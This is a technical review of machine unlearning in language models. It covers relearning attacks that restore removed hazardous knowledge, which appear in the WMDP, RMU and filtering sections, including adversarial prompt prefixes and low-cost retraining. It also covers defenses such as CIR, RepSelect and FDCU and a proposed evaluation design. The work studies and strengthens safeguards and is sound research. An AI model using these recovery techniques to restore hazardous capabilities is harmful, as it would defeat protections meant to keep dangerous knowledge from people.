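Suppression and backup encodings are harder to tell apart, because both leave the fact somewhere in the weights. If the fact was only suppressed, the relearned model should compute the answer with the same neurons as the original. If the fact had a backup, the relearned model should use different neurons, and facts with more backups should return more easily. Most relearning studies measure only the model's answers, so they can't distinguish suppression from backups.

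Relearning is evidence of redundancy only in some cases. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, the model can recover it from a single intact encoding, without any redundancy. If the model recovers it from a backup encoding, the redundancy is inside the network. The model may also relearn from new information in the training text. This involves redundancy if the model deduces the removed fact by combining a fact from the text with facts it kept, but not if the text simply states the answer.

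### Related text that omits the answer

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to ensure that the model could not learn the answers from the new training text by leaving them out of it. In one experiment, they took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this training and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. In a similar experiment with TOFU's fictitious authors, the model recovered book titles that were absent from the training text. The missing names and titles came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

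They also further trained the unlearned models on public text that was only loosely related to the removed material. For WMDP, they used general articles on the same subjects, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B's average rating was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.0 to 1.7 after unlearning, depending on the method, and at least 5.1 after the further training.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the recovered names. Unlearning had left some answers barely readable, so a model that only regained fluency would get a better rating even without the removed facts. Hu and colleagues also chose the articles to suit particular test questions. They made sure no text directly answered a question, but a related text can still help the model infer the answer.

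#### A pair of names

Their clearest experiment uses lists of common English names. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorize the lists, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times, and then made it unlearn them until it no longer produced the pair. They then trained it further on the same lists, each cut off at "Anthony", so the text never contained "Mark". The table shows how often the model then produced the pair when given new lists ending in "Anthony".

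| Amount of further training | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Most | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The zeros for a pair that appeared once show that the further training doesn't teach the pair by itself. The model must have kept something from the original lists, and it kept more when the pair had appeared more often.

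The seven appearances of the pair all repeat a single cue, so this apparent effect of redundancy may have another explanation. Repetition may have strengthened one encoding instead of creating several, and a strong association is also harder to suppress. A test of redundancy would need several different cues to "Mark".

Training on less closely related text recovered the pair less often. The model produced it in 20% of cases after training on English women's names and in 9% after training on gibberish. Gibberish contains no information about either name, so the 9% result suggests that almost any further training can weaken a block slightly.

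### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this date, the weights should come out the same as they would have if the true date had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

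I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, treated as uncertain, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights afterwards.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They choose facts that don't imply one another, unlearn all of them, train the model again on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened says almost nothing about the date of an unrelated one. The further training can therefore remove a block that affects all the dates, but it can't teach the model the dates in the test. They measure

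recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after further training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

The tests used dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. The recovery rate was at least 88% on all three sets, whether the unlearning method was RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, or training on wrong answers.

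The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly, a model with none of the relevant knowledge would still get 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean 57% correct, or about 80% of the original accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered.

The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain this result. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on harmless material fell to 25%, and further training still recovered most of the dates.

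#### Invented birthdays

For a fourth set, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented names before making it unlearn them. This let them use a model that had never been taught the birth years as a control. After training on four fifths of them, the control got at most 31.2% of the rest right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The further training therefore teaches a model little that helps it answer the rest.

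Unlearning also worked better on the birthdays. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training changes a model only superficially, and that facts added this way are easier to remove. If so, tests based on such facts, like TOFU, make unlearning look more robust than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

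Redundancy could also explain the difference, though Deeb and Roger didn't test this. During its original training, a model reads about a famous event in many texts, often alongside other events of the same period, while an invented birthday appears in only one kind of statement and can't be inferred from other facts. The model may therefore encode the famous date in more ways, and an unlearning method could miss some of them.

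To check that their method can detect hidden knowledge, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts remained intact in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but further training on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on others to 83%.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not release the others. A high rate shows that the facts were still in the weights, but either suppression or backup encodings could explain it. Suppression seems more likely to explain most of the recovery, because removing one shared block would restore unrelated facts together, while it is less clear why training on one date would strengthen the backup of another.

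### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests add information to the model, so researchers can't tell whether it had retained the answers or learned them during the test. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of those authors to recover.

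Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the questions. Since there are ten questions for each author, one question may also help a little with another. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that accidental patterns can be surprisingly useful. For example, always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. When they trained models on deliberately false biology documents, the scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models better at using such shortcuts, since false statements can't have taught the right answers.

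Recovery can also depend on how researchers score the answers. Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models further and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy returned to about its original level when the models chose a letter, but it didn't recover to that extent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after negative preference optimization.

A prompt can add information too. One earlier test put 100 automatically chosen tokens before each question and raised accuracy to about 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that spelling out the answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions would take 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle have contained them. This is unlikely, because the earlier researchers had fitted the prefix to fewer than ten questions. Feng and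 colleagues did use a prefix to raise the score of a model that hadn't been unlearned from 39.9% to 53.8%, but they fitted it on a model that had memorized the whole test.

The objection is also relevant to a well-known result from 2024. According to Feng and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues found that RMU's change was so shallow that very little further training reversed most of it.

#### Which designs escape the objection

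Further training could teach a model the knowledge again instead of recovering what unlearning left behind. The experiment with pairs of names avoids this problem because the further training never mentions "Mark", and it fails to produce the pair when the pair had appeared only once in the earlier training. The experiment with invented birthdays also avoids it, because Deeb and Roger measured how much further training improves a model that was never taught them.

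The problem also applies, in part, to their other sets of facts. These facts don't imply one another, but a model could still learn a shortcut, such as picking the longest option. If the original model scores 65%, that shortcut, which scores 46%, would by itself produce a recovery rate of 46/65 = 71%, though the figure may be different for their version because they filtered the questions. Such a shortcut is less likely with dates, which are all about the same length, and recovery there was just as high.

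The experiments with public articles have the same problem. Hu and colleagues needed to give the same articles to a model that had never learned the hazardous material, but they had no such model available.

A relearning test may itself teach the model the answers, which can make a successful removal look like a failure. This possibility weakens claims that unlearning failed much more than claims that it worked, because the extra information can hardly make a failed removal look successful. If a model still can't answer after such a test, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was removed.

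### Changes that further training doesn't undo

Several methods from 2026 try to explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse and to make it last.

#### Minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied which parts of a model's activations change during unlearning and which of these changes are later reversed. They used principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies, ordered from most variation to least. A few dominant components account for most of the variation in the activations for forget-set text, and many minor components account for the rest.

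For each component v, they calculated

recovery = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h_o)·v

where h_o is the original activation, h_u the activation after unlearning and h_r the activation after further training. A value of 1 means that the further training completely reversed the change along v. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor components.

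Their simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

where σ² is the variance along the component, t is the amount of further training and c is a constant. Related text varies along the same dominant directions as the removed text, so each training step corrects the model most along those directions. Suppose c σ² t is 3 for a dominant component. Its recovery is then 95%. A component with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3%.

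Removing only the dominant direction can leave part of a fact's effect in the model. Suppose a fact changes an activation by 10 along one dominant direction and by 1 along each of 20 minor ones. Deleting the dominant direction removes 83% of the squared length of this change, but the remaining part still has a length of √20 ≈ 4.5, spread over the minor directions. If the deletion is written into the weights, further training can quickly restore the dominant part, and the minor part may help to rebuild it.

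Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether models use the minor components in this way. Their dominant directions are also the ones along which activations vary most, and these may not be the directions that best separate one concept from another. The result therefore suggests a possible problem with directional ablation but doesn't test it directly.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the direction of the average activation and the dominant components from each activation before calculating the forget loss, so training acts mainly on the minor components. They tested it alone and together with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from each weight update. The starting method, MLP Breaking, pushes the output of a model's blocks of neurons away from its original direction. The table shows percent accuracy after unlearning and then after further training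 on separate facts, following Deeb and Roger's design.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

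MCU alone helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU to it lowered the final accuracy by another 3 to 9 points. The combined method brought all three results close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. How well this worked depended on the choice of components. When Xiao and colleagues removed two components instead of eight, the biology score rose to 36.7% after further training, worse than with CIR alone.

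#### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *RepSelect*. They find that the leading directions of hazardous text are mostly not specific to it. When they translated these directions into words, they got common English words and broad subject terms, while the minor directions corresponded to more specialized content. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 leading directions also accounted for 36% of the variation in the harmless text they wanted to preserve. Unlearning that changes these directions therefore damages harmless abilities, and further training on related text soon changes them back.

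RepSelect weakens the dominant directions in each update before applying it:

a' = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i)(a·v_i) v_i

Here a is the signal going into the update, v_i is one of the leading directions and λ_i is its strength. A leading direction ten times as strong as the weakest leading direction keeps a tenth of its signal, and directions outside this group keep all of it. Before removing anything, the method trains a temporary add-on that makes the model show the unwanted knowledge or behavior more readily, so that the update can target it.

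Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets, and stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. They then trained the models further on material that didn't overlap with the test. RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the other methods, with a median of 10.

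These ratios are large partly because the other methods achieved almost nothing under the same limit. For harmful responses about animal abuse, RepSelect's reduction was only about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that is the probability of one exact answer, and a model can express the same thing in many other ways.

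The results on hazardous biology are stronger. After RepSelect, Llama-3.1-8B gave the removed answers an average probability of 0.017 per token, which rose only to 0.033 after further training. Training designed to defeat RepSelect recovered less than ordinary training did. Given five example questions with answers in the prompt, the model got 0.1% of the test questions right, compared with 51.7% for the original. A model never taught this material would probably guess more of them correctly, so this score may partly reflect damage to how the model answers. Sondej and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well the method withstood further training. This makes the comparison fair, but the methods may do worse against a kind of training nobody tuned them for.

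#### FDCU

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* looks for the cause in individual weights. It argues that unlearning takes a shortcut by turning previously inactive weights into suppressors, which block an answer while the weights that produce it stay intact. Further training disturbs the suppressors, and the answer returns. The proposed method, FDCU, estimates each weight's contribution to the unwanted answer as

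contribution = weight × (change in the answer's log-probability per unit change in the weight)

A positive value means that the weight supports the answer. FDCU then scales down the update to each weight by two factors:

update = [1/(1 + αf)] × [1/(1 + βh)] × ordinary unlearning update

where f measures how important the weight is for harmless text, and h is 1 if its contribution to the unwanted answer is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. With β = 20, the second factor reduces the update to a potential suppressor by about 95%. The unlearning then has to weaken the weights that support the answer.

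In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 31.9% after unlearning with FDCU and 32.5% after further training. With gradient ascent, it rose from 37.6% to 52.4%. But CIR did almost as well as FDCU, with accuracy rising from 32.4% to 33.4%, and its final accuracy on cybersecurity was slightly lower than FDCU's. FDCU also uses CIR's forget loss in these tests, so the two factors add little here.

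An experiment on harmful requests with a smaller model gives better support for the idea that new suppressors make unlearning fragile. Without the limit on suppressors, the model refused about as many requests as it did with the limit, but after further training its refusal rate was 81.2% instead of 88.6%.

The further training in these tests may have been fairly mild. It used a random 20% of the forget set, while Xiao and colleagues trained on 80% of their facts. In their cybersecurity test, accuracy after CIR rose by 17 points, while it fell slightly in the FDCU study. The models and settings differ, so the comparison isn't direct. The FDCU study reports no check that the training facts and test facts are independent, although this matters less when the scores stay low.

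FDCU might have trouble with redundant encodings. If a backup encoding doesn't yet contribute to the answer, the limit on suppressors would protect its weights too. The method could still reach them if it recalculated the contributions after the main encoding had weakened and the backup had become active.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid leaving dangerous knowledge hidden in a model by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their strict filter used a word list and removed 8% to 9% of all documents. A lighter version used a classifier to put some of them back in the last stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the hazardous questions, they did only about as well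 as guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The most informative comparison used ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain little or nothing about the removed material. Training on these articles quickly undid the unlearning method Circuit Breaker but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Since the articles were unlikely to supply the answers, the models treated with Circuit Breaker must still have had most of the knowledge.

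Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaker to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstract, but none of the defenses withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

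Filtering can also be incomplete. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data of Anthropic models. This preserved useful abilities and lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, so the models could evidently still answer some of the questions.

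#### Protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in October, tests filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins.

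Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, because they would have gained more from the missing data. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions about changes to viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 for filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

Training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. This training taught the models the material for the first time, so it isn't relearning in the strict sense. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that anyone with suitable text could also reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. Ten thousand training steps is many more than other defenses withstand, but running them is inexpensive.

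Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether related knowledge could make up for the missing data. They trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. It seems that both models learned something about the task from the permitted data, and that this data replaced only a little of what the filter had removed.

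When the filter removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, and what the model had learned about the others didn't make up for the loss. Redundancy between families therefore appears to be limited, at least in these models. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and a model that can look up related proteins might do better.

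Scale AI describes a separate study with less encouraging results. Harmful knowledge appeared to persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models, and common techniques could recover it. A filter might miss some of the relevant data, or a model might infer some of the removed information from the data that remains.

Restoring filtered knowledge by training requires the data that the filter removed, and for proteins, most of that data is public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them for dangerous uses. Controlling the data looks more promising if, as they found, a model can't easily learn about one family from the others.

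## Evaluations that vary the number of cues

Researchers have counted the supporting paths to a fact, and Shah and colleagues reworded prompts to mention more related names. But the facts in those studies also differed in fame, wording or how many other facts the developer removed at the same time. To measure the effect of redundancy alone, an experimenter has to control how many paths lead to each fact, which is practical only with invented facts. No one seems to have run such an experiment in full on a language model, but published tests include most of its components.

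### Teaching facts by a known number of routes

Suppose an experimenter invents 2,500 lighthouses, each painted one of four colors, and randomly assigns them to five groups of 500. The training text states each lighthouse's color outright 20 times. For the first group, it includes no other way to learn the color. For the other four groups, it adds 1, 2, 4 and 8 ways to infer the color, respectively, and no two ways share a fact. For example, a reader could infer that Orrin's lighthouse is green because its keeper is Ansel Vey and Vey paints all his lighthouses green, or because its lamp came from a workshop that supplies only green towers.

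Each lighthouse gets 64 further sentences, whatever its group. A lighthouse with one extra route gets 64 sentences for that route, one with eight gets eight sentences for each, and one with none gets 64 sentences that have no bearing on its color. Without this rule, the model would train on more sentences about lighthouses with more routes, and their colors might survive a removal because of repetition alone. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tests for an effect of repetition by training models from scratch on invented biographies that appear more or less often, then unlearning some of them. The drawback of equal exposure is that a route repeated eight times may be weaker than one repeated 64 times. A second run with eight sentences for every route would show how much this matters.

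The facts also need to be arranged in the text the same way for every group. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models facts about invented people, either in single sentences or in passages that mixed facts to be removed with facts to be kept. When models had learned from the mixed passages, unlearning often destroyed both kinds of fact at about the same rate. It was more selective when each fact had its own sentence within the passage.

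The text contains eight routes to the color, but the network may end up with fewer. A pilot model trained on text about the keeper and his habits, but never on the color itself, will show whether the model can use that route at all. The experiment tests whether the usable routes are still separate when the removal method is applied. The forget set therefore contains only the direct statements of the color, as it would if a developer didn't know about the other routes.

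### Matching the removal methods

Stronger removal usually leaves less knowledge for any cue to recover, so comparing methods at arbitrary strengths would mostly measure how strongly each was applied. Experimenters should first adjust each method until the models score the same on direct questions and keep the same share of their other abilities.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do the second half of this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

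mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They choose α so that every model does equally well on material it should keep, then compare how much each has forgotten. In their main example, gradient ascent caused more forgetting and negative preference optimization preserved more of the material to be kept, so neither was clearly better. At equal retention, negative preference optimization caused more forgetting. *GRU* (2025) applies the same calibration at retention levels of 85%, 90% and 95%.

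Adjusting one setting generally can't match two scores, so the experimenter also has to vary how strongly each method trains. Some methods may never reach both targets, and the results should include those failures. Mixing also restores part of the original weights, which might bring back knowledge the method had removed. Running the best unmixed version of each method as well would show whether this happened.

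Using the same training settings for every method is no substitute for matching. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods on models that take both images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat a second method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs and seemed to have no effect. At five times that rate, the second method beat RMU by a wide margin.

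The target score for direct questions should be somewhat above chance, for example 30% when there are four colors. If two methods both score 25%, one may have unlearned just enough to reach that score while the other unlearned much more. It also helps to use a finer measure. Wang, Han and colleagues recommend extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the experimenter must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. Of the measures they compared, it was the most robust when they attacked the models. The experimenter should also match the models on different questions from those in the final test. Otherwise, a model that scored low by chance during matching will seem to have recovered knowledge afterwards.

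### Prompts and controls

Each test question asks for a lighthouse's color and comes with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 cues. Some cues, such as the keeper's name, can only prompt recall, while others, such as the remark about the pines, supply information themselves. The experimenter records which cues belong to routes the model was taught.

The never-taught model is trained on neutral sentences in place of both the direct statements and the facts that make up the routes. It then answers the same prompts, with the same cues, as the unlearned model. Without this comparison, an experimenter would mistake information in the prompt for knowledge in the model. The same objection applies to many relearning tests. If the unlearned model infers the color from facts it retains about the keeper, that counts as recovery, as it should for a dangerous fact. A second comparison model, taught the routes but not the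 direct statements, shows how much of the recovery is possible without any memory of those statements.

Irrelevant cues of equal length are another control, because a longer prompt may change a model's answers whatever it contains. A prompt full of lighthouse terms may also set off the suppression that Ling and colleagues found after RMU, so half the irrelevant cues should be about the lighthouse and half about something else. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) also tests for an effect of length, and concludes that its measure of how hard a fact is to unlearn doesn't merely track the length of the text.

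Relevant and irrelevant cues should also have the same sentence structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training on sentences structured like those in the forget set revived unlearned answers much more than training on another set that matched the format of the test questions. This result may not apply to prompts, which don't change the weights as training does, but matching the sentence structure is easy.

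When the removal is a directional ablation, the experimenter also ablates the same number of random directions as a control, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did. This helps distinguish the loss of a particular concept from general damage. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), deleting random directions hurt performance on the model's main task more than deleting the directions INLP had chosen. This didn't happen with LEACE. For methods that retrain the weights, the nearest equivalent is a model that has unlearned an equally large set of unrelated facts.

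*Amnesic Probing* also checks whether the model recovers when given back the missing information. Here, the prompt could state the color. If the unlearned model still answers wrongly, the removal has damaged its ability to answer the question, and its low scores elsewhere are poor evidence that it forgot the color. Sorting the wrong answers also helps. Shah and colleagues separate plausible mistakes from fabricated or incoherent text, and a model that was never taught the color should mostly make plausible mistakes.

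### Excess recovery

The unlearned model's score means little until one knows how well the other two models do on the same prompts. Excess recovery puts it on a scale between them:

excess recovery = (unlearned − never-taught) / (original − never-taught)

It is 0% when the unlearned model does no better than a model that never learned the fact, and 100% when it does as well as the original model. The following scores are invented to show the calculation.

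| Cues in the prompt | Never-taught | Unlearned | Original | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 43% |

With one cue, the excess recovery is (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 8%, and with four it is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50) = 43%. The unlearned model gained 40 percentage points from the three extra cues, but the never-taught model gained 25, so most of the improvement came from information in the prompt. The remaining 15 points raised the excess recovery.

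If each score comes from 500 independent questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 0% to 16% for the first result and 33% to 54% for the second. The first result is barely distinguishable from complete removal, but the second shows that removal clearly failed.

Excess recovery becomes too imprecise to be useful when the cues help the never-taught model score almost as well as the original. Suppose that, with eight cues, the never-taught model scores 0.92, the unlearned model 0.94 and the original 0.98. Excess recovery is then 33%, but the margin of error is about 44 percentage points either way, because the original and never-taught models differ by only 0.06. Experimenters should set a minimum for this difference beforehand and not report excess recovery when the difference is smaller.

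### The curves to expect

The experimenter varies the cues in the prompt and the routes in the training text. How each affects excess recovery should depend on what happens inside the model.

| Inside the model | As the prompt adds cues | As the text adds routes |
|---|---|---|
| All cues use a shared channel, which the removal cut | Stays near zero | Stays near zero |
| Cues use separate routes, and the removal missed some | Rises, then levels off | Rises |
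| The cues give the answer away | Stays near zero while raw scores rise, then becomes unmeasurable | Stays near zero |
| The removal suppresses answers when it detects the subject | Falls | Hard to predict |

As a rough calculation, suppose the routes are separate and a removal breaks each one with 90% probability, independently of the others. At least one route would then survive for 10% of facts with one route, 19% with two, 34% with four and 57% with eight. The same method could therefore look effective on facts with one route and fail on most facts with eight. The increase would be less steep if forgetting spread from one route to the next, and might also be less steep if the removal damaged names that several routes share.

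Better recovery with more cues doesn't prove that the routes are separate, because several cues together could also reach the answer through a shared channel that the removal only weakened, even if no single cue can. Testing the cues one at a time helps distinguish these cases. If the removal weakened a shared channel, cues that worked equally well before it should all work about equally badly after it. Some cues should restore the color almost completely and others hardly at all if the routes are separate, depending on which routes the removal reached.

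### Paraphrases, languages and pictures

Three published experiments taught or tested the same fact in several versions, and they disagree about whether this protects it.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri come closest to varying how a fact is taught. They trained one set of models on a single description of each invented fact and another set on three paraphrases, then unlearned some of the facts by gradient ascent or with task vectors. If each paraphrase added a route to the fact, the paraphrased facts should have been harder to remove. They report that unlearning did as well or better on the paraphrased facts in 44 of 48 comparisons, measured by how much a model forgot for a given loss of other knowledge. Because paraphrases also teach facts better, they divided each score by the model's score before unlearning.

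Many of the 44 wins are tiny, and the 48 comparisons overlap because each pair of models is scored in two ways. Still, the result counts against the simple view that more versions of a fact lead to more redundant storage. "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" and "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" connect the same two names, so the model may well store them in one place. Several paraphrases might even help it form a single clean encoding that is easier to remove.

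Translations behaved very differently. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports on a Qwen model that had learned the same facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning them in one language left most of the knowledge available in the others:

| Unlearned in | Change in English score | Change in Chinese score | Change in Russian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −93 | −9 | −4 |
| Chinese | −10 | −87 | −2 |
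| Russian | −9 | −5 | −63 |

The scores before unlearning were 97, 97 and 87. The results resemble what separate routes would produce, with one removal for each route. Separate storage seems more likely than a single copy of each fact that the model learned to withhold in one language. Before any unlearning, the model scored only 19 when asked in German, in which it hadn't been taught the facts, and a single copy that any language could reach should have produced a higher score.

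Chew and colleagues found a similar split between pictures and words when they made models unlearn real people, landmarks and other concepts. They then asked about each concept with a picture or by name. In one task, RMU cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 74.9% to 4.5% with a picture, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% with text alone. Gradient ascent with a retain loss brought both below 5%, but accuracy with pictures of concepts the model was meant to keep fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. So whether a second route survives depends on the method, and closing it may remove more of the harmless knowledge.

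### A robotics study with five levels of redundancy

The nearest precedent for varying redundancy itself comes from robotics. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, studied simulated robot arms whose controller receives a camera image and a separate plan, such as which of two bowls to pick up. If the arrangement of the scene already indicates the right bowl, the plan is redundant and the controller can learn to ignore it. They measured this as

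redundancy = 1 − H(choice | what the controller sees) / log(number of choices)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the choice. A value of 1 means that the scene settles the choice, and 0 means that it gives no help.

To vary the redundancy, the researchers replaced some training scenes with pairs in which the same scene appears once with each choice. They measured how far the plan could steer the robot. In one test with the original scenes, the robot reached for the first bowl in 90% of its successful grasps when the plan named that bowl, and in 71% when the plan named the other. The steering range is the difference, 0.19. The table gives the results of a separate test with five levels of replacement, again for successful grasps only.

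| Scenes replaced | Redundancy | Steering range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.234 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.110 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.052 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.000 | 0.64 |

The plan mattered more as it became less redundant, with a rank correlation of −1.00. A perfect ranking of five levels would occur by chance one time in 120. The pattern was less consistent when Cercola and colleagues also counted failed grasps, because the range peaked at 0.41 with 75% of scenes replaced and fell to 0.38 with all of them replaced.

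This behavior is what one would expect from the five-cue example. But the experiment removed no knowledge from any model, so it is a precedent for the method and only indirect evidence about unlearning. Estimates of redundancy for the original scenes ranged from 0.06 to 0.23 depending on which of three estimation methods was used, though all three put the levels in the same order. Cercola and colleagues also preregistered four predictions about the size of the effects, and none came true, so a first experiment on unlearning should probably predict the direction of the curves but not their height.

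### Finding duplicated facts with LUCID

The experimenter also needs to check that the training text contains only the intended routes, since a language model asked to write 64 sentences about a lighthouse may include an unintended clue. LUCID, a tool presented in *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), could help with part of this. It builds one knowledge graph from the forget set and another from the retain set. Each fact in a graph is a link between two things, such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts". LUCID then deletes from the forget graph every fact that also appears in the retain graph, and writes test questions about the remaining facts.

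Jiang and colleagues applied LUCID to the two collections in MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books. About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set:

| Collection | Facts in the forget set | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 |
| Books | 41,123 | 27,254 |

The overlap was worse among the facts that MUSE's questions cover. For the books, 2,922 facts matched a question before the duplicates were removed, and 473 did afterwards. Many of MUSE's questions therefore seem to penalize a model for remembering facts it was supposed to keep.

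On the news articles, removing the duplicates cut the number of apparent memories in the unlearned models by 71% to 73% on a strict test of wording, but cut the number of questions by only 45%. The duplicates had also inflated the average score for overlap with the reference answers by 20% to 26%. Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that earlier tests overestimated unlearning, but a higher overlap means that a model appears to remember more, so the duplicates made the unlearning methods look worse than they were.

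LUCID counts two facts as duplicates only if they match exactly, so it misses a color that can be inferred from two other facts. It also extracts some facts incorrectly. In a manual check, 76% of the facts it drew from the news articles and 61% of those from the books were accurate.

Leaving duplicates out of the test makes sense for a privacy request, but for hazardous knowledge it would hide the failure that redundancy causes. A developer removing such knowledge could instead treat LUCID's list of duplicates as a list of routes the removal has probably missed.

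### Facts taught late and facts learned in pretraining

A clear result with invented lighthouses might still not apply to what a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it reads most of its text. Deeb and Roger suspected that facts added in a short later stage are easier to remove, and Chew and colleagues have since found direct evidence. They taught two models about invented people and landmarks, then compared these with real faces and landmarks under negative preference optimization with identical settings. The models' knowledge of the invented items collapsed within one pass over the forget set, while their knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

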